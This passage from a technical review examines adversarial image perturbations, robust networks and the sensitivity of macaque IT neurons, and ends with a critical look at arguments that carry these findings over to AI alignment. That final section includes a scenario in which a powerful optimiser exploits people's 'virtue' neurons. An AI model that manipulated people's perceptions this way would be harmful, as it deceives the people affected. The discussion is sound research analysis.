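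*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studied the opposite of sensitivity by searching for images that differ from a photograph but leave a network's response largely the same. People then classified these images, and recognised those made with a robust ResNet-50 better than those made with a standard one. How well people recognised the various images also correlated strongly with how well every robust network tested recognised them, but this was true of only some standard networks. So people and robust networks ignore some of the same changes, as well as reacting to some of the same ones.

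People also disagree about images near the border between two categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to make nearly 20,000 ambiguous digits and collected answers from 246 people, after excluding 154 others who failed attention checks. The images that divided people most, which have no single human answer for a network to match, became a data set for studying individual differences.

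Small perturbations can disrupt human recognition more easily in small images than in standard-sized ones. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) attacked a network that combines several resolutions, using CIFAR-100 pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. The attack changed no colour value by more than 8 levels, yet most people mistook one house for a road, and they consistently saw a picture of the sea as a mountain. At this image size, that limit allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7, while the same change per value would give 12.2 at the standard size. The result therefore does not mean that people are fragile at ε = 1.7 in ordinary photographs. It is also preliminary, and a blurry thumbnail of a house may already resemble a road.

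### Images on which robust networks disagree

Robust networks have succeeded in steering people's choices, which seems to conflict with the results of Reznik and colleagues. They built images to make two robust networks disagree. On these images, the networks predicted people's choices no better than a coin toss, while the majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time.

The task was easy in most respects, with only eight categories and no time limit. Ten people judged each image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Because the images came from a generator, there was no clean photograph and no perturbation size ε. When people were certain, the networks still matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority answer of the other people matched about 93%, so unclear pictures do not explain the networks' poor predictions.

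The four networks had to match about 50% of people's answers on average, but one could still have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating people whose answers followed one network's predictions. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers, even on images built to make it disagree with another network. None of the four networks matched real people's answers nearly that often.

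A robust network can steer people's judgments well and still fail this test, as a small calculation shows. Let *u* be the direction in pixel space that most shifts people's judgments from "race car" toward "lion". Suppose the gradients of networks 1 and 2 are *u* + *v*₁ and *u* + *v*₂, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are components specific to each network. For simplicity, let *u*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ have length 1 and be mutually perpendicular.

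An attack like that of Gaziv and colleagues moves the image along *u* + *v*₁. Its effect on people is 1/√2, or 71%, of the largest effect that a change of that size could have, so the attack still works even though half of the network's gradient is irrelevant to people.

A search for disagreement has to make network 1 favour "lion" and network 2 favour "race car". It therefore follows the difference between their gradients:

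$$(u+v_1)-(u+v_2)=v_1-v_2$$

The part of the networks' sensitivity that people share cancels out. The rest moves the two networks' answers in opposite directions but doesn't affect people, whose answers then depend on whatever else is in the image, so each network agrees with them half the time.

The calculation also fits the results for networks tested on images built with two others. A third network with gradient *u* + *v*₃ does not respond to *v*₁ − *v*₂ either, so its answers, like people's, depend on the rest of the image, and the network and people share *u*. The four networks matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's answers on such images, well above chance but below the agreement among people. Real networks are not linear and probably share some of their peculiarities, so the calculation explains the pattern but not the exact percentages.

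Reznik and colleagues offer a related explanation, pointing out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph, while their generated images could lie anywhere. Distance alone cannot account for the difference, because the network that worked best for Gaziv and colleagues was trained on perturbations up to ε = 3 and still steered people at ε = 30. How the researchers chose the images must also matter, since one team searched for images that a single network classifies as, for example, a crab, and the other for images that two networks classify differently.

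The type of training may add to the difference. All the networks Reznik and colleagues tested were trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, and Gaziv and colleagues found that images made with such networks steered people's judgments significantly less well than images made with networks trained on ℓ2 perturbations. Nobody has yet built disagreement images from the networks that work best for steering people.

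Among the 17 other networks that judged the images, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. The 17 networks agreed with one another on 67.2% of the images, about as often as they agreed with people. That is surprisingly low, because Qian and colleagues found that robust networks agreed closely in their decisions about ordinary object pictures. Images selected for disagreement bring out each network's peculiarities, which evidently differ even among networks with similar training.

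People may also have such peculiarities. Reznik and colleagues note that an attack aimed at one person might produce images on which that person disagrees with everyone else, but nobody has a model of an individual's visual system accurate enough to design such an attack. The agreement of 85% or more was therefore measured among people who had not been targeted in this way.

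## How sensitive neurons could support stable recognition

Perturbations of ε = 2.5 to 4 overturned the category preferences of IT sites, but people naming animals rarely give the attacker's answer below about ε = 9. Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this gap. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, which a stronger attack on behaviour would reveal. Or some unknown mechanism may correct the errors of single sites, either across the IT population or in a later area that decodes object identity.

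The second answer may not require a special mechanism. A decision that combines many sites can be far more stable than any single site, or just as fragile, depending on how much the sites are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

### From single sites to a decision

Nobody knows exactly how later brain areas use IT activity, but a weighted sum of firing rates is a good first guess. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) tested 104 people on 64 recognition tasks, such as telling one car from seven others. They also recorded from hundreds of sites in V4 and IT in two monkeys, using the same pool of 5,760 pictures. Decoding rules based on pixels, simulated V1 responses or V4 responses poorly predicted which tasks people found hard. Weighted sums of average IT firing rates, with weights learned for each task, predicted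 this accurately. Majaj and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 neurons would be enough to match human performance. The objects varied in position, size, pose and background, but none of the pictures was adversarial.

Write the decision as a weighted sum of the responses of *N* sites, each measured in units of its own σ:

$$d(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,r_i(x)$$

If $g_i$ is the gradient of site *i* with respect to the pixels, a small perturbation δ changes the decision by about $\big(\sum_i w_i g_i\big)\cdot\delta$. The worst perturbation of length ε points along the summed gradient, so

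$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|d(x+\delta)-d(x)\big|\approx\varepsilon\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,g_i\Big\rVert_2$$

Each site's sensitivity gives only the length of its own gradient $g_i$, but the sensitivity of the decision also depends on the weights and on the angles between the gradients.

As an illustration, take 100 sites with equal weights of 1/100, each of which moves by 1σ under an attack aimed at it. If all the gradients are parallel, one perturbation moves every site by 1σ, and their average moves by 1σ too. If the gradients are perpendicular, the attacker has to divide the budget among 100 directions, and the average moves by only 0.1σ. In between, with a typical cosine *c* between two gradients, the worst case is

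$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}\;\sigma$$

| Cosine *c* | Attack on one of 100 sites: change in the average | Attack on the average of 100 sites | Attack on the average of 60,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ | 0.10σ | 0.004σ |
| 0.01 | 0.02σ | 0.14σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.1 | 0.11σ | 0.33σ | 0.32σ |
| 1 | 1σ | 1σ | 1σ |

Adding more sites helps only up to a point, because the worst case approaches √*c* as the population grows. Even a small overlap between gradients therefore limits how much protection averaging provides.

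Whether a shift changes the answer depends on how far apart the categories are. Suppose each site responds 0.5σ more strongly to dogs than to cats on average, and the decision boundary lies halfway between. A typical dog is then 0.25σ from the boundary. With *c* = 0.1, an attack on one of the 100 sites moves the average by 0.11σ, which is too little to cross the boundary, while an attack of the same size aimed at the average itself moves it by 0.33σ, which is enough for the dog to be classified as a cat.

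The 2022 experiment used only the weaker kind of attack, because it aimed each perturbation at one site. The monkey probably still saw a dog, but that would be unsurprising even if a population-wide attack could easily fool its visual system.

Weights of opposite sign can protect a decision further by letting the population correct errors through subtraction. Suppose two sites both respond to an outline and to a fine texture, with gradients of (1, 3) and (−1, 3) in those two directions. Each gradient has a length of √10, about 3.2, mostly from the texture. Half the difference between the two responses has a gradient of (1, 0). It keeps the full sensitivity to the outline and ignores the texture, so it is less than a third as sensitive overall as either site.

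A decoder would still have to learn these weights, and exposure to ordinary photographs would do little to favor them. If the texture hardly varies between photographs, ignoring it barely improves accuracy. Cancellation is therefore possible in principle, but something else would have to favor it, such as internal noise that affects both sites in the same way.

In their comment, Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. The example of outline and texture shows why they are unnecessary. They are insufficient because a decoder that puts large weights on small differences between stable sites can amplify a tiny disturbance. But the further claim that sensitive IT neurons "do not imply anything" about the robustness of perception is too strong. If the weights are known, the decision can change by at most the sum of each weight's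 size times that site's sensitivity, which is 1σ in the example with 100 equal weights. The recordings are consistent with a wide range of changes below that maximum, because nobody knows the weights or the angles.

The same mathematics applies to a robust ResNet-50, which classifies by taking weighted sums of 2,048 units, so the stability of single units does not determine how stable its decisions are either. But researchers can read a network's weights, compute its gradients exactly and attack its decisions directly, as adversarial training does at every step. A fair comparison would require attacking the monkey's decisions in the same way.

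### How much do the gradients overlap?

Gaziv and colleagues could raise one site's firing by several σ while nearby sites changed little. If the sites' gradients were parallel, this would be impossible because every perturbation would change the firing of all of them together. So an image change that strongly affects one site need not affect the whole population as much.

However, the result does not show that the gradients are close to perpendicular. The search looked for perturbations that would spare the other sites, and these can exist even when two gradients overlap heavily. If the cosine between them is 0.9, the part of the first gradient perpendicular to the second still has √(1 − 0.81), or 44%, of the full length. An attacker could use that part alone to move the first site by almost half the maximum without moving the second. In the single-target experiments, Gaziv and colleagues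 also chose sites partly to avoid strongly correlated responses, and this choice would tend to favour sites whose gradients overlap less.

Attacks on combinations of sites also worked, but they moved the population response more easily in some directions than in others. If all the sites' gradients were perpendicular and equally long, every direction would be equally easy, so the differences could come from overlapping gradients, unequal sensitivities, or both.

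The 2022 recordings probably already contain a better estimate of how much the sites' gradients overlap. The arrays recorded all 21 sites while the monkey viewed perturbations aimed at each one. If an attack on site A moves site B by 0.2σ, and an attack on B moves B by 1σ, the cosine between the two gradients is about 0.2, as long as responses are roughly linear and each attack nearly follows its target's gradient. Guo and colleagues do not report these cross-effects. The 21 sites form 210 pairs, enough for a rough average, although gradients at neighbouring electrodes may overlap more than those of distant neurons.

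### Many IT states for one percept

Gaziv and colleagues noticed that their perturbations had large effects on neurons but were nearly invisible. They suggest that the neural code may be degenerate, meaning that many different states of IT cortex correspond to about the same percept.

Weighted sums of neural activity can stay stable even when individual neurons are sensitive. Suppose IT activity varies along 1,000 independent dimensions, which Gaziv and colleagues consider a likely minimum, and recognition uses 100 independent weighted sums of that activity. Activity could then change along the other 900 dimensions without altering any of these sums. A perturbation in a random direction would, on average, change any single sum by about 3% of the perturbation's size (1/√1,000).

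Degeneracy explains well why an attack on an arbitrary site leaves the percept unchanged, but it is less clear why an attack aimed at one of the 100 sums should fail. Gaziv and colleagues moved IT activity in many chosen directions, and the direction that separates dogs from cats could be one of them. Degeneracy would protect recognition against every small attack only if IT activity were unusually hard to move along the directions used for recognition.

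Researchers could test that prediction by training a decoder to separate two categories from IT responses, then using the decoder's weights as the target direction. If the responses could be moved along that direction as easily as along others, degeneracy would explain only why earlier attacks went unnoticed. The 2025 experiments did not include a category decoder or test what the monkeys perceived.

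In the closest experiment, Yuan and colleagues altered images to target the joint response pattern of 22 face-selective sites, and misled both a decoder of neural responses and human observers. But the alterations were plainly visible, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks of ε = 1 to 4.

### Averaging over several glances

People move their eyes several times a second, and each movement puts a different image on the retina. A perturbation designed for one gaze position may not work at the next. Gaziv and colleagues also found no single pixel pattern that worked on every photograph in their simulations.

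Suppose a perturbation on a real object shifts a decision by 1σ at one gaze position, and its effects at the other four cancel out. Averaging over the five glances would reduce the shift to 0.2σ. Gaziv and colleagues found that unwanted effects on other recording sites partly cancelled in this way over five to ten images, equivalent to one to two seconds of viewing.

An attacker who knows the sequence of glances can avoid this problem by designing a separate perturbation for each glance. Gaziv and colleagues did this in their near-natural viewing test, and the intended effect persisted despite the averaging.

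Averaging over glances cannot be the main explanation, because recognition is already stable within one glance. In Guo and colleagues' detection test, people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for a useful eye movement, and could hardly tell perturbed photographs from clean ones at ε = 1. Ordinary recognition doesn't need several glances either. Majaj and colleagues note that accuracy after 100 milliseconds is within 92% of accuracy after two seconds.

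### Correction by recurrent processing

The first wave of activity through the visual system mostly runs forwards, from the eye to IT cortex. Recurrent connections carry signals sideways within an area and back from later areas. These signals could correct errors in the initial response.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, found signs of such a repair for images that are hard for networks. They compared two monkeys with AlexNet on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The monkeys did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" images and about equally well on 149 control images. They then recorded from 424 IT sites, trained a new decoder for every 10 milliseconds of activity, and noted when decoding of each image first became as accurate as the monkeys.

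The median time to reach that point was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The neurons started to respond at almost the same time for both, so slow transmission from the eye does not explain the delay. The delay also appeared when the monkeys looked at the pictures without a task. If recurrent processing also corrects adversarial errors, it could therefore have been active in the monkey in the 2022 study, which only held its gaze.

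Challenge images are difficult because of features such as clutter, hidden parts and unusual views, whereas adversarial images contain pixel changes optimised against the monkey's own neurons. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) cites a similar delay for partly hidden objects, with object-selective responses emerging 50 to 100 milliseconds later than for fully visible ones. Showing a noise pattern just after the picture, which probably interrupts recurrent processing, also impairs recognition of partly hidden objects more than fully visible ones. These findings make late correction plausible, but an optimised attack might also disturb the recurrent signals.

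Some of the correction may depend on areas beyond IT. Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, place part of the recurrent circuit in the frontal lobe. "Robust" in the paper's full title refers to recognition of images that IT solves late, not to resistance to small designed perturbations.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combined masking with brain scans and electrical recordings from the scalp in people. Recurrent processing changed activity in an object-selective area in two phases, at around 175 and 300 milliseconds, and moved it towards more high-level features. Both phases come after the 70 to 170 millisecond window in which Guo and colleagues counted spikes.

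Even within that window, a total spike count discards information. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from V1, V4 and IT while two macaques looked at 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They mainly analysed local field potentials, slow voltage signals that reflect the activity of many cells near an electrode. In the monkey reported in the main text, a linear decoder given each IT site's average over the usual 100 milliseconds classified 24.6% of the photographs correctly. A small recurrent network given the activity from 50 to 240 milliseconds in 20 successive steps reached 42.5%. The same type of network reached only 25.4% with the averaged activity and 30% with the steps shuffled, so the gain came mostly from the order of the steps.

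V4 also seemed to send IT different information at different times. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and this signal resembled activity in the early layers of a network. A later signal, from V4 at about 80 milliseconds to IT at about 120, resembled activity in the later layers and carried more information about categories.

A perturbation could therefore change a site's total count by disturbing the early signal while sparing most of the category information in the later one. It could also do the reverse. An area that uses the exact time course of activity might be easier to disturb than one that uses averages. Anthes and colleagues did not present adversarial images, so their data do not favour either possibility.

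The behavioural evidence for late correction is mixed. In the experiment with brief, masked pictures, the bias towards the attacker's category was significant in people's quicker answers but not in the slowest third, as one would expect if later processing removed some of the effect. But with the much stronger perturbations designed with robust networks, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so any late correction evidently fails against perturbations that large.

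### Measurements that would separate the explanations

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of how well IT populations encode objects under small attacks, or a record of how the disturbance develops over time. One experiment could provide both by recording from a few hundred IT sites while a monkey reports what it sees. The researchers would target single sites, the output of a category decoder and the monkey's choices in separate attacks with the same ε.

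| Explanation | Prediction | Decisive measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition is less robust than it seems | Better attacks on choices succeed at much smaller ε | Refit the attack every day on the monkey's choices |
| Many IT states give one percept | The decoder stays stable from the earliest spikes, even when the attack targets it | Attack the decoder instead of one site |
| Vision averages over glances | One glance is easy to fool, several are not | Compare choices after one fixation and after several |
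| Recurrent processing corrects errors | The decoder errs at first and recovers later, and masking makes errors more common | Decode every 10 milliseconds, with and without a mask |
| A later area corrects errors | The decoder keeps erring but the monkey answers correctly | Compare the decoder with the choice on the same trial |

The explanations are compatible. For example, a decoder might be three times as stable as single sites from the start and become even more stable after 150 milliseconds.

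A test for recurrent correction can mislead if the model used to design the attacks predicts early spikes better than late ones. The attacks will then disturb mainly early spikes, so the disturbance would fade even if the brain corrected nothing. Kar and colleagues found that networks explained about half of the variation in early IT responses to images but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds, although very deep networks and recurrent ones predicted the late responses better. Researchers could avoid this problem by fitting a second model to the late spikes alone and using it to attack them.

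The last row of the table has a similar problem, because a decoder that errs while the monkey is right may simply be a bad imitation of the monkey's own decoder. Directly changing neural activity would help. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose pictures and patterns of electrical stimulation for two macaques. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the changes in the monkeys' choices but tended to overestimate them. Using stimulation to reproduce the activity change caused by an adversarial perturbation, while the monkey views a clean picture, could show whether that change is enough to alter a choice.

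Monkeys can also notice artificial changes in IT activity. In *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026) found that monkeys detected stimulation with light least well when no picture was on the screen. The researchers ask whether recurrent activity hides the change or whether the change fails to pass a threshold in a later area. These possibilities are similar to those in the last two rows of the table. However, stimulation affects many neighbouring cells at once, which an attack through the pixels may never do.

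A different approach is to measure the sensitivity of the population without choosing a decoder. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) combines two quantities, the rate at which average responses change with the stimulus, $J$, and the covariance of the noise, $\Sigma$. Together they give the Fisher information:

$$F=J^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}J$$

Fisher information is high in a stimulus direction when even a small change in that direction is easy to detect from the population's noisy activity. If Fisher information were low for every small perturbation, no decoder could be fooled by much. But high Fisher information would not show that a given decoder can be fooled, because the decoder might ignore the change.

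The method is not close to ready for use on IT responses to photographs. The neural data came from gratings, which are striped patterns described by three numbers, whereas a standard photograph has 150,528 pixel values. The scale of the result also depends strongly on how many cells are included, so the researchers compared populations of equal size. For photographs, researchers would have to restrict the measurement to a few directions, such as the perturbations that worked best on single sites.

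### From IT neurons to the concept of goodness

Some readers of the 2022 paper have applied it to AI alignment. They argue that because the cerebral cortex has a broadly similar structure in areas for vision, language and planning, a person's concept of "good" should be about as robust as their concept of "dog". Since monkey visual neurons are no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network, they conclude that a machine could learn a concept of goodness at least as robust as a human one.

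The argument depends on first linking recording sites to concepts. Guo and colleagues measured spike counts at 21 sites, and nobody has shown that any of these sites is the monkey's concept of a dog. A concept that depends on thousands of neurons could be much more stable than any one of them, or about as fragile if their gradients overlap.

The inference from similar structure to similar robustness is even weaker. The paper's standard and robust ResNet-50s have the same architecture, yet their units differ about tenfold in sensitivity because of their training. Two areas of cortex with the same structure could differ just as much if they learned from different experience.

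Goodness also has no obvious counterpart to ε, the limit on pixel change. With photographs, researchers can set that limit and check that people still see a dog. There is no agreed measure of a small change to a moral situation, and a small change in the facts can rightly reverse a judgement, for example if a gift turns out to be stolen. Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes and a label that stays correct under those changes, and its success with photographs does not show how to obtain either for goodness.

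In a more pessimistic version of the argument, a powerful optimiser arranges someone's surroundings to excite their "virtue" neurons as strongly as possible. The result would feel extremely virtuous to that person, but no one else would see any virtue in it. This scenario is modelled on the dog pictures that excite a "gauge" site in a monkey's brain. But the monkey did not report what it saw, so the recordings do not show that it perceived a gauge, or that strong firing produces a strong feeling.

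One suggested remedy is to optimise for the typical response of a hundred people, hoping that their individual weaknesses average out. The formula for 100 sites applies to people too, with the same condition, so averaging would shrink only the weaknesses that people don't share. Images designed with a single robust network pushed many different people towards the same wrong animal, which shows that some weaknesses are shared, at least in vision.
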